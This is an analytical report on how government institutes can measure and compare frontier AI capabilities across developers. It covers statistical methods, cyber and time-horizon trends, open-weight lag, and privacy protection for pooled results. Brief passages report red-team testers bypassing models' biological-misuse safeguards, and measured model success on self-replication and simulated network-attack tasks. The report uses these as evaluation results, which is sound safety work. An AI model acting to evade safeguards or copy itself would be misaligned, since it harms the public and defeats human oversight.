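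UK AISI's researchers account for the grouping in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) by treating runs as belonging to tasks, tasks as belonging to a field such as coding, and fields as parts of an overall result. Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as results come in. It is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

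The method relies on partial pooling, in which results from one group of tasks inform the estimate for another. The fewer tasks a score is based on, the closer the estimate moves to the model's average across groups. Suppose a model averages 60% across several areas of cyber security but scores 90% on five tasks in one of them. Assume that scores typically vary by 10 points between areas and by 35 points between tasks. In a simplified version of the calculation, the score of 90% gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 35²/5), or 0.29, and the average of 60% gets the rest, so the estimate for the area is 69%. With 50 tasks, the weight would be 0.80 and the estimate 84%.

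The method of Luettgau and colleagues can also estimate the effects of test conditions, such as the harness. But at least some models have to run in more than one harness. If every model from Developer A used one harness and every model from Developer B used another, no statistical method could separate the effect of the harness from the difference between developers.

Their rule compares two models using the range that contains each model's true score with 95% probability. If the ranges do not overlap, the models count as different. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive, and if one range lies completely inside the other, the models count as equivalent. The last part is risky because a barely tested model could have a range of 20% to 80%, which would contain a well-tested model's range of 45% to 55%. The two would then count as equivalent even though the institute knew too little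 about the first model to tell. It would be safer to estimate the difference between the scores directly and decide in advance how small a gap would count as equivalence.

Repeated runs can also vary more than simple formulas predict. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added a term for this extra variation to an item response model, which then fitted the results of both a mathematics test and a tool-use test much better. Standard errors that omit the extra variation will tend to be too small.

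### Two published scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a public example of linking. Epoch AI, a research organisation, applies the logistic formula to scores from many public benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single item with a difficulty and discrimination, so it can use published averages without the results for each task. An early model and a recent one may have no useful benchmark in common, because the old benchmarks are too easy for the recent model and the new ones are too hard for the early model. Models released in between link the two, because some have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

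The index covers many developers, but it can't correct for unreported test conditions. If one company used a larger budget to get its published score, the index may count the resulting advantage as ability. A government institute with its own task-level records could link models in the same way and have much more control over the conditions.

CAISI has come closest to this in public, with its comparisons of Chinese and American models. It released the first on 30 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that it found the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber security. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own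 machines, so the results describe the models themselves and may not match DeepSeek's online service.

In its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to build a common scale. It used the simplest item response model, which assumes every task separates stronger from weaker models equally well. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On each test that required an agent, it used the same harness and token budgets for every model.

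CAISI converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, these ratings imply a chance of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

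DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were released only about two months before it. The choice of tests partly explains why CAISI found a larger gap. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public, such as PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, but V4 Pro was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. Giving mathematics more weight would probably narrow the gap.

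CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of the cyber tasks and used the item response model to estimate its score on the full set at 32%, much as in the worked example. This saves money, but it assumes that the untested tasks would have followed the same pattern.

UK AISI's comparison gives some support to CAISI's results. According to a summary on its website, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities matched those of a model released about four months earlier. CAISI's eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers all five fields rather than cyber alone, so it does not contradict UK AISI's finding.

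### One harness for every model

A standard harness may put some models at a disadvantage, because developers often design their models and tools to work together, and a model may do worse with unfamiliar tools or instructions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. CAISI used a basic agent from the Inspect framework for DeepSeek V4 Pro and its American rivals. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and budgets.

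If the harness lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. CAISI's published checks do not show whether it does. The centre reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to confirm it was running the model correctly. But a model can answer those questions without tools, so the check could not reveal a poor match between the model and the agent harness. Some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit on PortBench could come from such a mismatch. The basic agent could instead have lowered the American models' scores more, in which case the true gap would be larger.

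If each developer used its preferred harness, the score would describe a model and its tools together, and a company that spent months adapting its harness to similar tasks could beat a company with a better model. That score would still be right for some purposes, such as estimating what a cyber attacker could do. An attacker will use whichever harness works best, so an institute making that estimate should look for the highest score it can get.

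An institute can learn more by running each model in both the standard harness and its developer's own harness on a sample of tasks. Suppose Developer A's model scores 60% in the standard harness and 64% in A's own, while Developer B's scores 50% and 68%. A's model leads by 10 points in the standard harness, but B's leads by 4 when each runs in its developer's harness. An institute that used only the standard harness would miss that B's model could solve more of the tasks. The institute should report both comparisons and the amount of work that went into each harness, because B's extra 18 points may reflect months of engineering that A could repeat.

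## Detecting a trend across the whole sector

A sector-wide trend is a change over time in what several developers' models can do. The best model may improve, whichever company made it. A capability that only one developer's model had may spread to other developers' models. Open-weight models may catch up with closed ones. These changes can happen separately. One company can raise the best score without others catching up, and several companies may reach last year's best result in a year when the best score barely rises.

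A government can ask one company to hold back a dangerous model, but if several companies have such models, they would all have to agree, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

### The best model so far

The broadest public account is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of AISI's own tests. It focuses on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model. The UK government released the report on 18 December 2025 and planned to use it to inform policy and its work with developers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

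Most of the charts track the best score that any model had reached by each date:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone in the first years of a career | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
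| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |

The self-replication tasks cover things a model would have to do to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying computing power.

These charts are good evidence that the best models improved, but they show little about how widely the improvement was shared across developers, because UK AISI left out the names of models and companies. For example, two models passed 60% on the self-replication tasks, but a reader can't tell whether they came from the same developer.

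There is less evidence on safeguards. UK AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This compares only two models, and the institute found that simple, widely known attacks still worked on some other recent systems.

UK AISI warns that its results are not a forecast and that success on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world. It also thinks it may have underestimated the models, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not give them the largest possible computing budgets. The charts place each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025, UK AISI tested a later version. If the later versions were better, the early models look stronger than they were at release, and the real improvement was faster than the charts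 show.

AISI intended to publish regular editions. As of 25 November 2026, its list of posts included no second edition, though AISI had published several shorter updates on cyber security.

### Measuring the pace

UK AISI tracks cyber progress through the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that models can complete. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. It therefore grows about 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A one-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about 43 months at the slower pace and 25 months at the faster one.

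In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which the Trends Report gave as an upper bound. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

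Part of the fall from 8 months to 4.7 may come from the choice of start date. The 4.7-month estimate begins in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, first appeared. The Trends Report's chart goes back to early 2023. If progress was slower at first, a line fitted to the whole period would be flatter than one fitted to the recent models alone, even if the pace had not changed since 2024.

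UK AISI checked whether the faster estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so no single model explains the change. This check cannot reveal a problem with the tasks, because every model took the same ones. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimated times for the rest. If the estimated times were too high for the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons would be too long and the doubling time too short.

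### How long it takes to confirm a change of pace

Suppose an institute wants to know whether the horizon's doubling time is still 8 months or has fallen to 4.7. The two rates are 1/8 = 0.125 and 1/4.7 = 0.213 doublings a month, a difference of 0.088. The institute tests one model at the start of the period and one at the end. Each measured horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, so it could easily be 40% too high or 30% too low.

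The growth between the two models then has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 doublings. For the rates to differ by two standard errors, 0.088 × *T* has to reach 1.41, so *T* is about 16 months. At the faster pace, the horizon would have grown more than tenfold by then.

Testing more models shortens the wait. If *n* models are spread evenly over *T* months and each has a standard error of *σ*, the standard error of the fitted rate is

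σ / (T √(n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))))

With *σ* at half a doubling, the time needed to separate the two rates is:

| Models tested | Months needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 8.4 |

Testing a third model halfway through does not help, because a point in the middle has no effect on the slope. Testing several models near each end is more efficient. With two at the start and two at the end, detecting a change of pace would take 11.4 months, about the same as with ten spread evenly. A single developer seldom releases two leading models at nearly the same time, but two competing developers often do. An institute with access to both developers' models can therefore detect a change sooner than either company could from its own.

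The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the developers' models follow the same trend. If a test has only a few long tasks and they happen to suit AI, it will overestimate every new model's horizon, and adding models will not correct the error. A standard error of half a doubling may also be too low for the newest models. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 40 hours, implies a standard error of about three-quarters of a doubling. With errors that large, a comparison of two endpoints would need about two years of data.

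### A capability that spread

The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is a good public example of a capability spreading. The attack has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, which no one defends, and is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 also reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second developer had a model with this capability.

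By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished the simulation, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10. Moonshot released the model 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It planned to make K3 downloadable by the end of July.

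An institute could record this spread by counting the developers whose models have passed a fixed level. The count for The Last Ones went from one in April to at least three in July. But the result depends on where the institute sets the level. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the leader by the date of the first complete attack. By average progress it was about five months behind, because it averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier.

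Whether a model reaches a level of one success in ten attempts also depends heavily on luck. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten tries, while one with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of never finishing. If the institute required three successes, the 10% model would pass only 7% of the time, and a model with a 50% success rate would still pass about 95% of the time. The stricter level is better for dating when a capability becomes reliable, but one success may be enough for judging danger, since an attacker can often try again.

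UK AISI has so far tested only one developer's models on a harder simulation. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, failed every time. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, a count of developers above this level would be one out of one tested, and a registry should mark the other companies as untested rather than failed.

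### How far open-weight models trail

An analyst measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that performed as well and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, UK AISI published its first analysis of this kind for cyber security, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its headline range, a lag of 4 to 7 months, comes from two kinds of test.

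On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. V4 Pro's lag there was therefore probably longer than the headline range. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

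The gap had been 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. Other estimates vary with the measure. The Trends Report took its figures for the gap from external data, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of public results compiled by Epoch AI.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
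| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking | Leading models to late 2025 | 4 months |
| METR's time horizon | Leading models to late 2025 | at most 8 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's public cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

UK AISI's results and those in the Trends Report both show a longer lag on long tasks. The Trends Report suggests that trailing developers may tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that open models may be weaker on long tasks. Either way, a lag estimated from a general ranking could understate how much time cyber defenders have.

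The same lag can also represent different gaps in capability. If the best models' horizon doubles every 8 months, the leader's horizon is 1.6 times as long as that of a model 5.5 months behind. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the leader's is 2.3 times as long. When progress speeds up, open-weight models can therefore fall further behind in capability even as their lag in months shrinks.

The July estimate is also backward-looking. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, before the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so its four-month lag could not show how soon an open-weight model would match those two. Kimi K3's results gave a partial answer a few weeks later. It finished The Last Ones once, but in a separate test of 41 software flaws it never ran arbitrary code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI report that the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

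Once an open-weight model catches up, it may be much cheaper to use. UK AISI put the price of a full-length simulation run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost less than one with either of the others, although it got less far.

### Setting an alarm

An institute that monitors trends should decide in advance which result would lead it to warn ministers. UK AISI does not specify one in its article on the pace of cyber progress. A simple rule would be to warn ministers when a new model scores more than two standard errors above the existing trend.

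If the trend has not changed and errors are normally distributed, each model has a 2.3% chance of triggering this alarm by accident. With 20 new models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The institute could instead wait until models from two developers have passed the limit. With four developers releasing five models each, that reduces the chance to about 6%.

The stricter two-developer rule delays a genuine warning until a second developer catches up. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the delay would have been weeks. It could be much longer if one company were far ahead, so an institute might brief a small group after the first result and issue the wider warning after the second. No single developer could apply this rule to unreleased models.

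The 6% figure again assumes independent errors. A fault that affects every developer's models at once would defeat the rule.

### Changed tests

A larger computing budget can raise every score at once. UK AISI found that time horizon rose sevenfold when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. If an institute raised its budget this much between one year's tests and the next without rerunning the older models, it could mistake the effect of the larger budget for a year of progress.

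UK AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its trend so that results stayed comparable over time. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But a fixed limit can distort the measured pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

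The first figure describes what models can do cheaply, and the second describes what they can do for someone willing to pay. An institute should publish both, since neither is the true rate of progress.

Changing the tasks in a test can also shift a trend. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, despite doing better overall. A small replacement test with too many of those tasks could show a decline. Public rankings have similar problems. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Artificial Analysis changed the method behind its index in 2026, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added. Western models improved in the same period, so the change in the gap reflects both the new method and real progress.

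Even an unchanged test can mislead if someone extends its trend too far. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on that date. The prediction was partly a joke. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When the day came, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, by the count in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

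### Missing models

If an institute temporarily cannot test the leading developer's models, the best score in its records will flatten and then jump. Suppose the leader's horizon is four hours in January and doubles every six months, while a rival stays six months behind. The institute tests the leader's January model, then no more of the leader's models until the following January. Meanwhile, it tests the rival's models, which reach 5.7 hours in October.

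When access returns, the leader's newest model has a horizon of 16 hours. The best score appears to have risen from 5.7 hours to 16 in three months, a doubling time of two months, although both companies improved at the same steady pace. An analyst can avoid this mistake by fitting a separate trend for each developer, or by comparing the new model with the leader's previous one.

A new version of a familiar model can cause a smaller jump. UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before. A chart that dated both checkpoints to the model's announcement would show only the better result, not the improvement between them.

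### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Scores on it then level off, and an institute may mistake the limit of the test for a slowdown in progress. Estimates can also become so uncertain that a modest improvement looks enormous.

UK AISI's short cyber tasks had reached this point by May 2026. Only six of them would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with the low token limit.

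Six perfect results are weak evidence of high reliability. If a model either always solves or always fails a given task, a model that can solve only 61% of long tasks still has a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. To show with 95% confidence that a model can solve at least 80% of them, the institute would need a perfect score on 14 long tasks.

The simulations are also becoming too easy. In April UK AISI predicted that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not separate the best models or reveal a trend, and it began building harder ones. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the AI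 minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had not expected a model to solve it until the following year.

When two models always succeed, they can still be compared by the time and money they need. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An institute that stores time and cost with each result can therefore keep following a trend for a while after scores reach 100%.

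A misconfigured router made the Zero Energy simulation easier than UK AISI had intended by giving the models a simpler route to the protected systems. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the fault probably does not explain the difference between the models.

### What confidential results add

METR and Epoch AI publish trends, so an institute has to show that its private records add something. The public and private figures for the overall pace of progress are close. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results and 4.7 months from its own cyber tests. Epoch's public index put a leading open-weight model 6–7 months behind on cyber, close to UK AISI's range for an earlier model.

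Outsiders can also investigate a sudden jump. After Anthropic claimed a major advance in cyber capability for the Mythos models, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find to test the claim. Other researchers can question the choice of evidence in such an analysis and redo it. They cannot do that with a confidential trend, so a government that relied on one would have to trust its institute to have noticed every changed budget and saturated task.

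The case for confidential results is strongest before a model's release, when public data may not exist. Public trackers can also be late with models that are already out. UK AISI had its 4.7-month estimate in February 2026 but did not publish it until May. If horizons kept to that trend, they grew by more than half in those three months. Its 2025 measurements of the open-weight lag did not become public until July 2026.

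Institutes can also run tests that outsiders cannot, including tests of closed models without their safeguards. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk biology tasks because publishing them could help someone misuse a model. METR's software tasks cannot replace these biology tasks.

Public data is probably good enough for tracking the general rate of progress. Confidential results are more useful for finding out whether several unreleased models share a dangerous capability, and for following fields where the tests themselves are sensitive. This advantage is still mostly theoretical. UK AISI published both companies' results on The Last Ones within weeks, and it has not described a case in which its private records revealed a spread that public data missed.

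Adding more test scores would not fix a bias that all the tests share. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that software can mark, and that data from OpenAI and Google on their real internal work shows much shorter task lengths. The criticism about tidy tasks would also apply to many of UK AISI's private tasks. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam adds that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality, so the public cannot make this comparison for every leading developer. An institute could ask each company to measure its internal use in the same way and store the measurements alongside the test results.

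## What a pooled figure reveals when few developers contribute

An institute that finds the same dangerous capability in several unreleased models may want to warn people without disclosing any one company's result. It could publish an average without naming the companies. Statistical offices publish company turnover this way, but usually from many contributors. Only about five companies develop the most advanced closed models. By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. With so few contributors, someone can often work out one company's score from the average with simple arithmetic.

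### Working back to one developer's score

Suppose five developers' models score 80, 60, 50, 40 and 30 on a cyber test, and the institute publishes only the average, 52. Anyone who knows there were five models can multiply to get the total, 260. Someone who also knows the four lower scores, which add up to 180, can subtract them to get the exact top score, 80.

A rival may not need exact scores. Suppose the leading model is unreleased and the others are on sale. The developer that scored 60 knows its own result and can estimate the other three by testing the public models. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, its figure for the leader has a standard error of √3 × 5, or about 9 points, which is precise enough to show that the developer is probably behind.

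Someone who knows none of the other scores can work out one developer's score from two averages published at different times. If the institute adds a sixth model and the average rises from 52 to 55, the total has risen from 260 to 330, so the new model scored 70. If one of the original five developers instead replaces its model and the average rises from 52 to 57, that developer's score rose by 25 points.

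Statisticians use the term "differencing" for subtracting one published figure from another to isolate a smaller group. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives the example of one table covering people aged 15 to 19 and another covering those aged 15 to 18. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the 19-year-olds.

A "best so far" line, which tracks the highest score any model has reached, offers even less protection because each new high is one model's exact score. When Mythos Preview set a new high on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, the institute named it. If the institute had published an unlabelled line instead, readers could have guessed which model it was because Anthropic had just announced it.

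Publishing a count of developers can also disclose individual results. If an institute that has tested all five developers says exactly one has a model that can complete an attack, that developer learns it is ahead of the other four. If the institute says all five do, everyone learns every developer's result. The Government Analysis Function calls this second case group attribute disclosure, because readers learn something about every member of a group without singling anyone out.

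### What readers can infer from UK AISI's charts

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report leaves out the names because AISI wanted to show broad trends rather than compare developers. But many of the charts plot the best result so far against release dates. A reader who can date a jump to within a few weeks can look up which models came out then, and there may be only one or two candidates.

In its report, AISI compares the safeguards of two unnamed systems and links the improvement to new protections at several companies, citing OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. A reader might also guess from this that one of those two made the better-protected system, although AISI does not say so.

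Another chart shows progress through a simulated network, with a separate row for each model. A developer that had received its own model's results might recognise that row and know that the others belonged to different models. A row can also reveal a weak result, which a line showing only the best result so far would leave out.

These guesses could be wrong, partly because some of the older results came from later versions of the models. A wrong guess could still damage a company, which might have to disclose its real score to correct it.

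The risk from these charts was probably small. All the models in them were public by the time the report appeared, so rivals could already test them. In 2026 UK AISI named models in several of its cyber reports. Results for unreleased models, or from secret biology tests, would be more sensitive.

### Rules from official statistics

Statistical offices have long had to publish totals without exposing the companies or people behind them. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* distinguishes an external attacker, who contributed nothing to the total, from an internal one, who can subtract their own contribution. If a figure has two contributors, each can work out the other's contribution exactly. Even with five, disclosure is a risk if one contributor accounts for most of the total.

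The simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors. The Government Analysis Function treats an average or total as unsafe if it comes from only one or two respondents, or if one or more respondents dominate it. The example has five contributors, so it meets a minimum of three, but anyone who knows four of the scores can still work out the fifth.

Social surveys often sample less than 2% of the population, so an outsider can't be sure that a particular person took part. AI testing lacks this advantage because CAISI's agreements with developers are public, and nearly all the leading American companies have one.

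*Producing Safe Tables* explains that a dominance rule flags a figure as unsafe if the *n* largest contributors account for more than *k*% of the total. With *n* at 3 and *k* at 70%, the example fails because the three highest scores account for 190 of the 260 points, or 73%. Five equal scores of 52 would pass, since any three would account for 60%. But someone who knew four of them could still work out the fifth.

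The p% rule is about how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution. A figure is unsafe if

total − largest − second largest < (p/100) × largest

In the example, the developer that scored 60 can subtract its own score from 260 and conclude that the leader scored at most 200. That estimate is 120 points above the leader's actual score of 80, an error of 150%. If *p* is 10 or 20, the average passes easily.

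This result is misleading, because a score with a maximum of 100 is already known to be below 200 without the average. The rule suits figures such as turnover, where one company's can be hundreds of times larger than another's. It also does not account for what the second-largest contributor knows about the smaller ones.

A stricter version, the pq rule, assumes that the second-largest contributor can estimate the smaller contributions to within *q*%. If *q* is 10, the 120 points from the other three developers are uncertain by 12 points, which is 15% of the leader's score. The average is then unsafe if *p* is 20 but safe if *p* is 10. An institute would have to decide how much developers know about one another before it could choose *p* and *q*.

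Rounding works better than it might seem to, because anyone who works back from an average of five scores multiplies the rounding error by five. The table shows what someone who knew the four lower scores could learn about the leader:

| Rounding | Published average | Possible score of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 80 |
| To the nearest whole number | 52 | 77.5 to 82.5 |
| To the nearest 5 | 50 | 57.5 to 82.5 |
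| To the nearest 10 | 50 | 45 to 95 |

Rounding the average to the nearest 10 would still show a broad improvement. If every developer gained 10 points, the published average would go from 50 to 60. But the leader alone could rise from 80 to 94 without changing the published figure, so readers would miss the kind of jump they might most want to know about.

An institute could also delay publication. The Government Analysis Function notes that recent business data can be especially valuable to competitors, so revealing an old score does less harm. But an old score may be easier to work out from the average, because by then rivals can test more of the models included in it. Delay also defeats the purpose of a warning about unreleased models. At UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons would grow 2.4-fold during a six-month delay.

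The remaining option is to ask developers for permission. Under the British rules for business surveys, the statistics office can publish a figure that discloses one company's data if the company consents in writing. Getting consent from five developers is far easier than from thousands of businesses, and it would let the institute publish accurate figures. But a developer with an embarrassing result might refuse.

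### Differential privacy

The p% and pq rules depend on assumptions about what an attacker already knows. Differential privacy avoids this by adding random noise to a result, so that changing any one contribution has only a limited effect on the probability of each possible published figure. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of scores *D* and *D′* that differ in one developer's score, and any set of possible results *S*,

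P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more protection. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so any published figure is at most about 2.7 times as likely if the leader scored 80 as if the leader scored 10. This holds even if the reader knows the other four scores.

A standard method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Its scale is the largest change one contributor could cause, divided by ε. Changing one of five scores from 0 to 100 moves the average by 20 points, so for ε = 1 the scale is 20. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 28 points.

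This much noise would make the published average almost useless. It would be more than 20 points away from the true average of 52 about 37% of the time, and it would fall below 0 or above 100 about 8% of the time. Anyone who used it to calculate the leader's score would multiply the noise by five, so their error would have a standard deviation of 141 points. With 500 contributors, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points.

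Raising ε to 10 would cut the noise to 2.8 points, but some published figures could then be 22,000 times as likely under one score as under another. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection because the values of ε add up, so four quarterly averages with ε = 1 each total 4 for the year. To keep the total at 1, the institute could use 0.25 each quarter, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of 113 points on a test marked out of 100.

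### Calculating without seeing the scores

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Secret sharing is one way to calculate the average. The leading developer splits its score of 80 into five random-looking numbers, such as 412, 907, 233, 18 and 510. These add up to 2,080, but everyone agrees to ignore the thousands, which leaves 80. The developer keeps one number and sends one to each of the other four companies.

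The other developers do the same with their scores. Each developer then adds up the five numbers it holds and announces the subtotal. The five subtotals add up to 260, again ignoring the thousands, and dividing by five gives 52. No developer has had to show anyone its score. Even someone with four of the leader's five numbers would learn nothing from them, because the missing number could make the total anything.

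Secret sharing protects the scores during the calculation, but the average is still exactly 52, and anyone who knows the other four scores can work out the fifth by subtraction. It also can't stop a developer from entering a false score. An institute that has run the tests already has the scores, so secret sharing would be more useful for results that developers have not given the institute.

A secure enclave does a similar job with specialised hardware, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes. The chip encrypts the data in its memory with a temporary key that even the owner of the computer cannot read. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks the fingerprint against the software it has agreed to, then sends its data. The enclave runs the calculation, releases the result and shuts down.

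Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. An enclave could compare the balances and release only the answer. But if the poorer one has £3 million, she learns from the answer that the other has more than £3 million, even though the enclave kept both balances secret.

An institute could program an enclave to refuse any request that covers fewer than five developers, or to stop after a fixed number of answers so that users can't compare many slightly different averages. Someone would still have to decide which averages are safe to release.

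Enclaves also require some trust. Trask and colleagues say the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the basic guarantees, but acknowledge that leaked keys or a software flaw could also undermine them.

### What the pilots have shown

The pilots so far have dealt with a different problem, in which the evaluator wants to keep its questions from the developer and the developer wants to keep its model from the evaluator.

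In 2024 OpenMined, which builds privacy software, ran a small trial with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went on transferring the data, running the test and returning the results. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

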